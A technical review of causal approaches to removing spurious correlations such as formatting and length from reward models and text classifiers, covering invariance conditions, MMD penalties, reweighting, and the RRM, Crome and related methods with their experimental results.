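The theorem implies no independence condition for causal-direction data with both confounding and selection, a combination that is easy to imagine in a filtered preference dataset. It also assumes that $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ have no common cause. The bold-text graph in the first section violates this assumption, because stronger language models both use more bold text and make fewer mistakes. The path bold ← writer → accuracy has no collider and does not include the label, so it is open whether or not we condition on the label.

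Suppose half the answers come from a strong model that is accurate 80% of the time and uses bold text 80% of the time, and the other half come from a weak model with rates of 40% and 20%. Then 72% of bold answers are accurate, compared with 48% of plain ones. A scorer that measured only accuracy would violate marginal independence, and unless the labels recorded accuracy perfectly, it would violate conditional independence too. Veitch and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their work, because the penalty then discards more information than it should. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) finds a similar problem when the particular objects sampled differ between data sources. In its graph, even the causal features are distributed differently across sources within each class.

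Sometimes an analyst knows each text's source, such as a website, but can't measure the spurious feature. For this situation, *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) adds a third condition, that the label be independent of the source given the model's internal representation of the text. Each of the three conditions suits a different family of graphs, and enforcing the wrong one may make a model depend more on the spurious features. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to learn from the data which condition applies. They reason that a representation can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, whereas satisfying the wrong one means discarding predictive information. Their method needs sources that differ in several respects, and it chooses among three fixed families of graphs.

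### Passing the test without being invariant

A scorer can satisfy the right independence condition without being invariant, because the condition constrains only the distribution of scores, not how each text's score changes when the irrelevant feature does. Suppose that, for every combination of label and formatting, half the answers in a dataset are about programming and half are about history. A scorer gives 1 to bold programming answers and plain history answers, and 0 to all others. Half of the bold answers and half of the plain ones then score 1, so the distributions match exactly, both overall and within each label. Yet adding or removing bold text would change the score of every answer.

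Comparing scores within each topic would reveal this scorer's behaviour, but the same behaviour in another scorer could go undetected if it depended on a variable that nobody measured. The example adapts a construction from *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023), which proves that no set of independences limits how often a change in $Z$ changes a predictor's output. The paper also shows that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that $Z$ does not influence. If $Z$ influences all of them, the only invariant functions are constants. This is discouraging for a feature like tone, which can affect nearly every word of an answer.

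In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) reach a more favourable result for fairness, where $Z$ is a characteristic such as race. They find that invariance is equivalent to marginal independence when $Z$ affects the recorded label but not the true one, as with biased labellers. It is equivalent to conditional independence when the data are selected on the label, and to calibration (the label is independent of $Z$ given the prediction) when the data are selected on the inputs. In a test on census income data with simulated biases, an invariant predictor's groups differed by at most 0.004 on the measure matching the bias and by 0.08 to 0.82 on the other two.

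That test shows only that invariance produces the independence. Inferring invariance from the independence depends on Anthis and Veitch's assumption of faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. In the scorer above, a positive effect of bold text on programming answers cancels a negative one on history answers. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a naturally occurring process. But training with a penalty on differences between distributions favors any parameters that remove the difference, including those that do so by cancellation, so faithfulness is harder to assume after training.

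Training on edited copies of the texts avoids having to choose which independence condition to enforce. It also avoids the gap between what holds across a distribution and what holds for each text. Wang and Veitch prove that if the edits change only spurious features and cover all their possible values, a model trained to make the same prediction for every copy of a text becomes the best invariant predictor under any of their causal graphs. Rewriting answers is an attempt to approximate such edits.

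### What invariance buys and what it costs

An invariant predictor can keep working when a spurious correlation changes. Theorem 4.2 applies to new data with the same causal graph and the same proportion of each label, but different confounding or selection. For instance, a model trained mostly on clothing reviews might be used on book reviews. Under the theorem's conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training data also has the lowest expected loss of any invariant predictor on the new data. The predictor relies only on the relation between $X_Z^\perp$ and $Y$, which stays the same when the link between $Z$ and $Y$ changes.

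Anti-causal data meet these conditions automatically. In the causal direction, the association must be purely spurious, and the data may have confounding or selection but not both. With confounding, the effect of the common cause $U$ must also simply add to that of the text:

$$Y = g(X_Z^\perp) + \tilde{g}(U) + \text{noise}$$

This formula would hold if readers gave every book review a few extra votes, but not if they gave extra votes only to detailed book reviews, because detail would then add more votes for books than for clothing, and no single predictor would fit both categories.

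Optimising a policy against a reward model causes a different kind of shift, for which Theorem 4.2 gives no guarantee. Optimisation changes the content of the answers as well as their formatting, and it may also change how often answers are good.

The theorem also compares invariant predictors only with one another. By Theorem 4.4, the best of them also has the lowest worst-case loss among all predictors, over every shift of this kind, if the earlier conditions hold, the association is purely spurious, and each value of $Z$ occurs with more than one label. Otherwise, invariance can discard useful information. In Veitch and colleagues' example, $Y$ and $Z$ are each 0 or 1, and the text shows only whether both are 1. Changing $Z$ can change the text, so an invariant predictor must ignore the text and always give the same output. But when the text shows that both are 1, the label must be 1.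 If $Y$ and $Z$ are independent coin flips, using the text lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.69 to 0.48.

The useful information lost in this way is $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, such as the completeness that an answer gains from being longer.

### The review experiments

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory in 2021 with BERT, a very small language model by current standards. They trained it with a penalty based on *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. The marginal penalty compares the model's outputs across values of $Z$ over all texts, and the conditional penalty compares them within each label.

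In the first experiment, the model predicted whether an Amazon clothing review came with four or five stars. The researchers flipped a coin to choose which of two meaningless suffixes to attach to the words "the" and "and". They then sampled the reviews so that the suffix matched the label only 30% of the time. After training, they swapped the suffixes and counted how many predictions changed. Star ratings shape the text, so under the theory, the conditional penalty is the appropriate one. At its best setting, 1.4% of predictions changed, with little loss of accuracy. At the marginal penalty's best setting, 2.8% changed, and high strengths of that penalty greatly reduced accuracy.

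A second experiment used sentiment, measured by star rating, as the spurious feature. The researchers tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. One model predicted helpfulness votes, a causal task with confounding, and the marginal penalty made it less sensitive to the swaps. Another predicted whether the product was tagged as clothing, an anti-causal task. The conditional penalty helped this second model, but the marginal penalty made it more sensitive to the swaps than it was with no penalty.

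The matching penalty also helped when the correlation changed. The helpfulness label agreed with sentiment in 30% of the training reviews, and when it agreed in 80% of the test reviews, a model without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty did better on those reviews but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

A third test used MNLI, a dataset in which the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, which makes the task anti-causal, and they often used words like "not" for contradictions. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst-performing combination of label and negation, but the marginal penalty did not improve it. When the conditional penalty was too strong, however, the model gave the same prediction for every input.

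Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, used the same causal categories to test *invariant risk minimisation*. This method needs training sets in which the shortcut's strength varies, but it doesn't need a measurement of the shortcut itself. It tries to learn features on which one classifier is optimal in every set. In one setup, an inserted word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and never in the test set. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, the method scored 6.9 to 58.1 points higher than ordinary training when the shortcut reversed, and 2.2 to 11.7 points lower when it didn't. They kept the label proportions constant. According to Wang and Veitch, the method generally fails on anti-causal data when those proportions vary between training sets.

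### Reweighting before matching

The conditional penalty is hard to estimate because it divides each training batch by label as well as by $Z$. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, point out that if 10% of labels are positive, a batch of 16 has only about two positive examples to compare. Veitch and colleagues had used batches of 1,024. One response is to use a better estimator, such as the measure proposed in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), which under certain conditions is zero exactly when conditional independence holds.

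Makar and colleagues instead change the data so that the marginal penalty becomes the right one. They work with anti-causal data and give each example the weight

$$u(y,z) = \frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)}$$

If $Y$ and $Z$ are each split evenly and agree in 90% of examples, the examples where they agree get a weight of about 0.56 and the rest get a weight of 5. This weighting makes $Y$ and $Z$ independent, which closes the path from $Z$ through $Y$ to $X_Z^\perp$.

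With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough to remove the shortcut. In a finite sample, the results depend heavily on a few examples with large weights, and the penalty reduces this noise by excluding predictors that rely on $Z$. Makar and colleagues derive the gain for a linear predictor. Let $B_\perp$ be the largest extent of the inputs along the direction in which the average input changes with $Z$, and $B_\parallel$ their largest extent in the remaining directions. If the predictor's weights have length at most $A$, and there are $n$ examples with $Y$ and $Z$ already independent, an upper bound on how well the predictor can fit random noise falls from

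$$\frac{A\sqrt{B_\parallel^2 + B_\perp^2}}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{A\,B_\parallel}{\sqrt{n}}$$

when the penalty makes the distributions match exactly. If $B_\parallel$ and $B_\perp$ are equal, the penalised predictor reaches the same bound with half as many examples.

They tested this on photographs of birds, with the background as the shortcut. Models with the marginal penalty performed best even when bird type and background were unrelated in the training data. This advantage disappeared when the backgrounds were hard to tell apart. A second test used chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the shortcut. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia, while in the shifted test data 50% of each group did. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score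 than a random patient without it.

| Training method | Test data like the training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Neither weights nor MMD penalty | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty only | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The unweighted marginal penalty does not match the graph, and it scored ten points lower than the combined method on unshifted data. Although the conditional penalty matches the graph, it did no better, which Makar and colleagues attribute to the small batches.

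They add that their results extend to other graphs as long as the association is purely spurious. This seems too optimistic for causal-direction data with confounding, such as preferences from biased labellers. In such data, $Z$ and $X_Z^\perp$ are initially independent, and the label is a collider between them. Weighting examples by their label and their value of $Z$ selects on both, which opens the path between $Z$ and $X_Z^\perp$ and creates a correlation that the marginal penalty would wrongly penalize.

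## Adding answers written for other prompts

Weights and distribution penalties require someone to name the spurious feature and measure it in every answer. Liu and colleagues wanted a method that also covers features nobody has listed. In an ordinary preference pair, both answers are about the prompt, so a reward model can often predict the label from the answers alone. RRM therefore places answers under prompts they were not written for. Such a *prompt-mismatched answer* should lose to one that addresses the prompt, even if it is long, polite and neatly formatted. Contrast Instructions, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues discuss, swaps in similar instructions or answers instead of random ones.

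### Fifteen pairs for each prompt

The algorithm makes two copies of the dataset, shuffles each, and lines them up with the original. Every prompt then has six answers beside it: its own chosen and rejected answers, and two pairs from other prompts. Suppose the prompt asks for a pancake recipe, and the shuffles bring in two answers about tax deadlines and two about sorting a list in Python. Six answers form 15 pairs:

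- The two recipes form one pair, which keeps its original label.
- Eight pairs combine a recipe with an answer about tax or Python. The recipe wins, even if it is the one that the labeller rejected.
- Six pairs contain no recipe. They get a *tie label*, which sets the target probability to 0.5.

If a model scores each answer separately and the gap between the two scores is $d$, its loss on a tie pair is

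$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

This loss is lowest when $d = 0$, so it penalizes any preference between two off-topic answers, whether that preference is based on length, tone or a feature nobody has thought of.

The labels come from two d-separation statements about the graph in which the artifact $A$ has no arrow to the label $C$. The first is $A \perp C \mid (Y_1, Y_2)$, which means that once the two answers are fixed, the artifact gives no further information about the label. RRM applies it by keeping the answers and changing the prompt. For example, the chosen tax answer beats the rejected one under the tax question, but the two tie under the pancake question, so no function of the answers alone can fit both labels.

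The second statement, $A \perp C \mid S$, means that among pairs with the same contextual signal $S$, the artifact makes no difference to the label. Here RRM keeps the recipe as the winner and varies the losing answer, which changes the artifact but not the label.

The first statement is weaker than it looks. The text of two answers determines their length and formatting, so these features can't vary once the answers are fixed. The independence then holds even if labellers choose by length, so it doesn't help distinguish the two hypotheses. The method is useful because it shows the model the same answers under several prompts.

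Adding fourteen new pairs per prompt would turn 700,000 preference pairs into more than ten million, and most of the new ones would be too easy for the model to learn anything from. Liu and colleagues therefore train an ordinary reward model first, run it on a random half of the added pairs, and keep those where the predicted probability differs from the target by at least 0.2. They keep a recipe-against-tax pair if the model gives the recipe a probability of 0.8 or less, and a tie pair if it gives either answer 0.7 or more. The final training set has 2.4 million examples, so about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million sampled pairs, roughly a third, passed the filter.

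### How the added pairs weaken a shortcut

Suppose bold text appears in 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones. Before filtering, each prompt has nine pairs with a winner. In five of them the winner is an answer that labellers originally chose, and in four it is one that they originally rejected. For the losers the numbers are reversed. Bold text therefore appears in

$$\frac{5 \times 60\% + 4 \times 40\%}{9} \approx 51.1\%$$

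of the winners and 48.9% of the losers. The gap has fallen from 20 points to about 2.2, a ninth of its former size, and the same would happen to any other feature without anyone measuring it.

The incentive to use the shortcut shrinks accordingly. If bold text occurs independently in the two answers of a pair, only the winner has it in 36% of the original pairs, and only the loser has it in 16%. A scorer that uses only bold text does best on these pairs with a bonus of $\ln(36/16) \approx 0.81$ for bold text. Adding the eight pairs that have a winner lowers the best bonus to 0.09, and adding the ties as well lowers it to 0.05.

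The filter can even reverse a correlation. If the first model favors longer answers, the pairs it gets wrong will often have a short on-topic answer and a long off-topic one, and the filter keeps these pairs. In Liu and colleagues' original data, the chosen answer was the longer one about 60% of the time. After filtering, the chosen answers were on average shorter than the rejected ones, probably for this reason.

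### Results with Gemma-2

Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary pairwise reward model and an RRM version, both starting from Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's open model with nine billion parameters. The 700,000 original pairs came from eight public datasets, the largest of which was UltraFeedback. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Section | Ordinary model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 |
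| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 |

Most of the gain is in Chat Hard, where the ordinary model was barely better than guessing. The tie labels may have caused the four-point loss in Reasoning by training the model to ignore correctness when both answers are off-topic. Correctness is partly a context-free feature, since a reader can often see that a proof or a program is broken without knowing the question. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar when they discuss a smaller model.

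They then used both reward models to pick the best of N answers from Gemma-2-9b-it and to label its answers for DPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval-2 and the average answer length in characters.

| Reward model | Use | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 8 | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 |
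| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

The length correction can't account for all of this gain, because the raw win rate also rises, even though the answers in the best-of-N runs are about 40% shorter. Going from 8 to 64 candidates adds 15 points to RRM's length-controlled win rate and less than 4 to the ordinary model's. With RRM, selecting from more candidates doesn't change the average answer length.

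ODIN, which has a separate output for length so that the quality score doesn't have to reflect it, produces the shortest answers. Its raw win rate is lower than the ordinary model's, while RRM's is higher. But on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model grades out of 10, ODIN scores highest at 8.39, followed by RRM at 8.31 and the ordinary model at 7.27. RRM scores slightly higher than ODIN on the first turn and lower on the second.

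The version without ties does even better on MT-Bench, at 8.44, and is less than a point behind full RRM on AlpacaEval-2. The ties contributed very little in this experiment, which is surprising because they are the part of the method that most directly trains against preferences that ignore the prompt.

A two-billion-parameter Gemma model gave weaker results. RRM raised its RewardBench average from 71.01 to 72.25 and its Chat Hard accuracy from 42.54 to 49.01, still no better than guessing, while Reasoning fell by two points. When choosing among 64 answers from the larger Gemma, the small RRM model still achieved a length-controlled win rate of 60.42%, compared with 47.32% for the small ordinary model and 40.52% for the large ordinary one. The small ordinary model outperformed the large one here even though it scored almost ten points lower on RewardBench. It selected shorter answers, averaging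 2,316 characters against 2,992.

The RRM models also trained on more than three times as many examples as the ordinary models. More passes over the original pairs would probably not have closed the performance gap, since Liu and colleagues found that a single pass worked best. But training an ordinary model on 1.7 million extra on-topic pairs would have better isolated the effect of the mismatched answers.

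### Does the artifact lose its influence?

According to Proposition 3.2 in the RRM paper, if a reward model trains on both the original and the added pairs, the graph has no arrow from the artifact to the label. The proof is by contradiction. Such an arrow would make the two independence statements fail, but the added pairs satisfy them by construction.

The original pairs are the weak point of this proof. Independence given $S$ must hold at every value of $S$, including values typical of two on-topic answers. None of the added pairs contains two on-topic answers, and the labels on the original pairs are unchanged. If labellers favour bold text when choosing between two equally good recipes, that preference remains in the augmented data.

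A scorer can therefore fit all the added labels and keep the whole bias. Let $\text{rel}(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer is on-topic and 0 otherwise, let $\text{bold}(y)$ be 1 if it contains bold text, and take

$$r(x,y) = \text{rel}(x,y)\,\big(6 + 0.81\,\text{bold}(y)\big)$$

An off-topic answer scores 0, so two off-topic answers tie. An on-topic answer scores at least 6 and beats an off-topic one with probability above 99.7%. Between two on-topic answers, the one with bold text wins 69% of the time, as in the original labels. Best-of-N sampling and DPO mostly compare on-topic answers, so a policy would still get the full bonus of 0.81 for bold text.

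Whether training produces such a scorer is a separate matter. It has to combine two features, and a simpler scorer just adds them up:

$$r(x,y) = M\,\text{rel}(x,y) + b\,\text{bold}(y)$$

If $M$ is large, the on-topic answer beats the off-topic one whatever $b$ is, so these pairs have almost no effect on the bonus. Ties do affect it, because both answers are equally relevant and only bold text separates them. The table shows the bonus that minimises the loss for each kind of scorer, using the 60% and 40% from above and no filter.

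| Scorer | Original pairs | With added pairs that have a winner | With ties as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only bold text | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Adds a large relevance term to a bold bonus | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Gives the bold bonus only to on-topic answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

This calculation assumes idealised scorers. Experiments by Liu and colleagues give some idea of how closely real ones resemble them. In one test, they put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the altered data. They sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, added the phrase to a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of them, and counted how often each model selected an answer beginning with it. The RRM was more robust than the ordinary model, both here and in a second test, where they planted bold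 text and an emoji in the chosen answers and added only the emoji to the candidates.

All the candidates in these tests were on-topic, so a model that had learned to reward the phrase only in on-topic answers would have shown no improvement. RRM training evidently did not produce such a model. But a fully invariant model would select answers with the phrase about as often as the researchers had planted it, since they placed it at random. Being more robust than an ordinary model does not establish that the phrase has stopped affecting the reward.

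The length results from the run without ties support the same conclusion. The DPO policy's answers averaged 1,722 characters, one fewer than with ties. If the reward model had simply added a large relevance term to a length bonus, removing the ties should have brought the length bias back. The pairs with a winner must have produced most of the reduction in bias, presumably because the filter kept those in which relevance had not yet outweighed other features.

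### What ordinary reward models know about the prompt

If reward models already recognise off-topic answers, most of the eight added pairs with a winner will teach them little. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether seven released models do this by scoring each answer under its own prompt and four random others. The answer scored highest under its own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 20% by chance. When they replaced the answer with a fixed polite reply, the reply scored highest under the original prompt only 19% to 21% of the time, so the models were responding to the match between prompt and answer, not to the prompt itself.

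A reward model can learn to recognise relevant answers from little preference data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss on 6,667 ordinary preference pairs. An answer's score fell by about two standard deviations when they paired it with a random wrong prompt. For most of the released models, the score fell by about three standard deviations, and it fell less when the wrong prompt asked for a related task. Mismatched answers from related prompts would therefore be harder training examples than random ones.

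A reward model can be good at telling which prompt an answer belongs to and still be badly biased toward bold text. ArmoRM nearly always chose the bold version in Zhang and colleagues' test, but it picked out the right prompt 99% of the time when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used its helpfulness output. However, ArmoRM was not trained on RRM's tie pairs.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, measured the gap between two answers' scores rather than the score of one. They took preference pairs that the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B had trained on and replaced each prompt with random others. The score gaps still centred on their original values, so the model preferred the chosen answer by about as much as before, even though neither answer now had anything to do with the prompt.

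These two findings are compatible because a wrong prompt lowers both answers' scores but leaves the gap between them. Ordinary models therefore look more like the scorer that adds relevance to a context-free preference than the one that rewards artifacts only in on-topic answers. RRM's ties penalise this gap. However, the gap is not necessarily an artifact, because the chosen answer may also be better written or more accurate.

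A reward model also has to judge which of several on-topic answers best suits a particular prompt, and random mismatches don't train it to do this. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this ability with sets of four answers in different styles, each paired with a prompt written to suit it. In one set, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which picked the right prompt 99% of the time in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, averages 70% on this benchmark. An older Skywork model averages 65%.

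### When the off-topic answer should win

In four of the eight pairs that combine an on-topic answer with an off-topic one, the winner is an answer the labeller had rejected. Liu and colleagues argue that the rejected answer should still be acceptable because a language model usually wrote it in response to the prompt.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Its measure of how well an answer reflects its prompt distinguished chosen from rejected answers only about 50% of the time, which is chance. By this measure, rejected answers are no less relevant than chosen ones, though a relevant answer can still do more harm than good.

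The clearest cases are in safety data. Suppose someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the labeller rejected an answer with working instructions. RRM's rule labels those instructions as better than a pancake recipe, although the recipe is harmless. If the shuffle brings in a refusal written for another dangerous request, the rule prefers the instructions to that as well, even though the refusal would suit this prompt. Ties cause a related problem when one off-topic answer is safe and the other is not, because the label trains the model to score them equally.

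Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules could teach unwanted behaviour in such cases. They propose using a separate safety model to discard examples with unsafe winners, or having a language model check the labels against rules on safety, style and factual accuracy. Both remedies require deciding which context-free features should count, which RRM was meant to avoid. The problem does not show up in the benchmark results. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety section rose by more than five points for the larger Gemma model and stayed the same for the smaller one. Safety data was only a small part of the training mixture, so most of the rejected answers were probably mediocre rather than unsafe.

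### Measuring the prompt-free part instead

Mismatched prompts can also serve as a measuring instrument. Mao and colleagues split the score gap between two answers into a *prompt-free* part $\Delta r_2$, which depends only on the answers, and a *prompt-related* part $\Delta r_1$, which is the rest. They define the prompt-free part as the amount that has to come off the gap so that, averaged over prompts, the model prefers neither answer:

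$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce the two answers. The average decreases steadily as $\Delta r_2$ grows, so a binary search finds the solution without a second reward model.

For example, suppose the gap is 3 under the original prompt and 1 under all others, and the original prompt has half the weight. The equation holds at $\Delta r_2 = 2$, because $\sigma(1)$ and $\sigma(-1)$ average to 0.5. The answers alone account for 2 of the original gap of 3, and the prompt accounts for the remaining 1.

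During training, Mao and colleagues update the reward model on pairs with a small or negative $\Delta r_2$ and postpone the others, which they may use later. In data where longer answers usually win, the postponed pairs are mostly ones the longer answer won, because a preference for length already predicts those results. A larger share of the updates therefore uses pairs the shorter answer won.

They tested this on a subset of SHP, a preference dataset built from Reddit posts, in which the chosen answer was the longer one in 80% of pairs. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the RewardBench average was 50.6 after ordinary training and 55.8 with the new ordering. In another test, they copied half of the SHP pairs, reversed the labels, and added an instruction to each prompt that justified the reversal, such as a request for the shortest possible response. A model that ignores prompts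 can't fit both versions of a pair. Ordinary training scored 52.0 without the copies and 46.4 with them, while the new method scored 51.6 with them. Unlike RRM's random mismatches, these copies keep both answers on the original topic.

Mao and colleagues also trained their own RRM models, which provides an independent test of the method. The table shows averages over three runs. The RewardBench figures come from models trained on 300,000 pairs from the same mixture that Liu and colleagues used. The AlpacaEval-2 figures are length-controlled win rates obtained with reward models trained on SHP.

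| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Mao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Llama-3-8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| RewardBench, Mistral-7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| AlpacaEval-2, DPO | 30.5% | 39.5% | 40.6% |
| AlpacaEval-2, best of 4 | 33.2% | 35.3% | 38.5% |
| AlpacaEval-2, best of 32 | 35.8% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

RRM also outperforms ordinary training with other base models. In best-of-N sampling, however, its advantage is much smaller than the 11 to 22 points in the original experiments, and the raw win rate falls from 42.5% to 38.4% with 4 candidates and barely changes with 32. These differences from the original results could come from the training data or the base model.

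Mao and colleagues attribute their lead over RRM to using mismatched pairs only for measurement. They argue that updating a reward model on artificial combinations of prompts and answers interferes with the meaningful preferences it has learned. The drop in reasoning accuracy that Liu and colleagues reported fits this explanation, but RRM raised reasoning accuracy from 78% to 82% in the Llama-3-8B replication. The lead is also small for DPO, at 1.1 points with standard deviations of about 1. Like RRM, the decomposition has difficulty with legitimate context-free qualities, because a pair whose chosen answer is more accurate can have a large prompt-free gap and therefore get lower priority in training.

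Lu and colleagues strengthen the influence of the prompt instead. They object that RRM relies on added data and never measures how far an answer fulfils the prompt's intention. Their own measure assumes that a prompt should be reconstructible from an answer that addresses it. They took 20,000 prompts with four answers each, used a language model to convert the answers into lists of features, and trained a linear decoder to predict the model's internal representation of the prompt. What the four answers share should mostly reflect the prompt, while differences in style should average out. The squared error of the reconstruction, $s(x,y)$, is low when an answer reflects its prompt.

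In a test of the decoder, GPT-4o-mini rewrote chosen answers in a different style with the same factual content. The original answer had a lower error than the rewrite 87.7% of the time. The proof that the error hardly depends on artifacts assumes that an answer's representation is the sum of a prompt component and an independent artifact component. Length would violate this independence, since prompts that ask for essays get longer answers.

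In training, Lu and colleagues add $k$ times the difference in reconstruction error to the score gap inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k\,[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)]\big)$$

If the rejected answer has the lower error, the added term is positive and shrinks the update. The term is switched off when the chosen answer's error is much larger, because a safe refusal can look off-topic compared with a harmful answer that does what the prompt asks. With Gemma-2-9b-it and 70,000 pairs, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%.

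According to the paper's derivation, the reward that minimises this loss is the ordinary reward minus $k\,s(x,y)$. An ordinary model's bonus for bold text therefore remains in full unless bold text also makes the prompt harder to reconstruct.

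## Rewriting an answer to change one quality

Random mismatches teach a reward model to recognise relevance, but the answers a policy produces are usually all on-topic. Crome adds training pairs in which both answers are on-topic. A language model rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as accuracy, and the reward model is trained to prefer the better version. Srivastava and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite the answers in their main experiments, starting from about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback.

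### From one preference pair to ten new ones

1. Gemini reads the question and both answers, then names five attributes that matter for judging answers to this question. The prompt asks for attributes that don't overlap, with importance scores that add up to 1.
2. For each attribute, Gemini lists five "causal elements", meaning things in an answer that raise or lower the attribute. The prompt for this step shows which answer the labeller accepted.
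3. Gemini rewrites the rejected answer five times, improving one attribute each time, and the chosen answer five times, worsening one attribute each time. The instructions ask for a significant change to that attribute and none to the others.
4. Another prompt checks each rewrite. The rewrite should fail if the attribute has barely changed or if anything else has.
5. The labels follow from the construction. An improved answer beats the rejected answer it came from, and a chosen answer beats its worsened version.
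6. A reward model trained only on the original pairs scores the new ones. As in RRM, a pair stays in the training set only if the predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the target.

Crome doesn't pair an improved answer with the chosen one, because the improved answer may still not be better. The loss doesn't use the importance scores, so improving an attribute with a score of 0.1 counts as much as improving one with a score of 0.3. Crome also places pairs of answers under unrelated questions and labels them as ties. After filtering, the training set is about 3.5 times its original size.

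### An example about global warming

In an example from the paper's appendix, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Both answers give a table listing greenhouse gas emissions and land use changes. The chosen answer opens with "Sure, here is a table", explains that the gases trap heat, mentions the clearing of forests, and closes by noting that global warming has many causes. The rejected answer has none of this and ends by referring the reader to a "Table 1" that isn't there.

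| Attribute and importance | Rejected answer, improved | Chosen answer, worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 0.30 | explains the greenhouse effect and why darker surfaces absorb more heat | says the gases "make the sky brighter" and that there is one major cause |
| Completeness, 0.25 | adds that the gases trap heat, an example about deforestation, and a note on other causes | leaves the description column empty |
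| Clarity, 0.20 | adds that the gases trap heat, an example about deforestation, and a gloss on "albedo" | drops the trapped heat and the forest example |
| Format, 0.15 | adds an introductory sentence | turns the table into running text |
| Conciseness, 0.10 | strips out the table's header row | adds chatty and repetitive sentences |

Nine of the ten rewrites passed the check. The more concise version of the rejected answer failed, presumably because removing the header row damaged the format.

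The nine that passed also change more than the intended attribute. All the improved versions drop the reference to "Table 1", whichever attribute they were meant to improve. The versions meant to improve completeness and clarity add the same sentence about trapped heat, word for word, because Gemini had listed explaining the mechanism as an element of both attributes. The padded version of the chosen answer introduces an error. It says that cleared land causes warming because it reflects sunlight back, right after saying that cleared land reflects less, so this pair teaches the reward model about accuracy as well as conciseness.

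### Why Crome needs no list of spurious features

Two answers by different writers differ in dozens of ways, and you can't tell from the label which differences mattered. A rewrite keeps most of the original's text, so the effect of what they share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

Suppose a reward model adds $a$ points for accuracy and $b$ points for bold text, and in every original pair one answer has both and the other has neither. These pairs determine only the sum $a+b$, which is about 3 if the better answer wins 95% of the time. In a pair that differs only in accuracy, the rewards differ by $a$. If labellers also preferred the accurate version in 95% of such pairs, $a$ would be about 3 and $b$ about 0, even if nobody had identified bold text as a problem.

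Crome's labels are less informative than that, because they always prefer the better version. The loss on the rewritten pairs keeps falling as $a$ rises above 3, and the original pairs then push $b$ below zero to keep the sum at 3. Taken to the limit, this would make the model penalize bold text. The overshoot is probably limited, because Crome trains for only one pass over the data and filters out pairs that the first model already confidently gets right.

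Rewriting answers to change their accuracy can correct a bias towards bold text that arose because accurate answers happened to use it more often. Like RRM, this method doesn't remove the labellers' real preferences from the original data.

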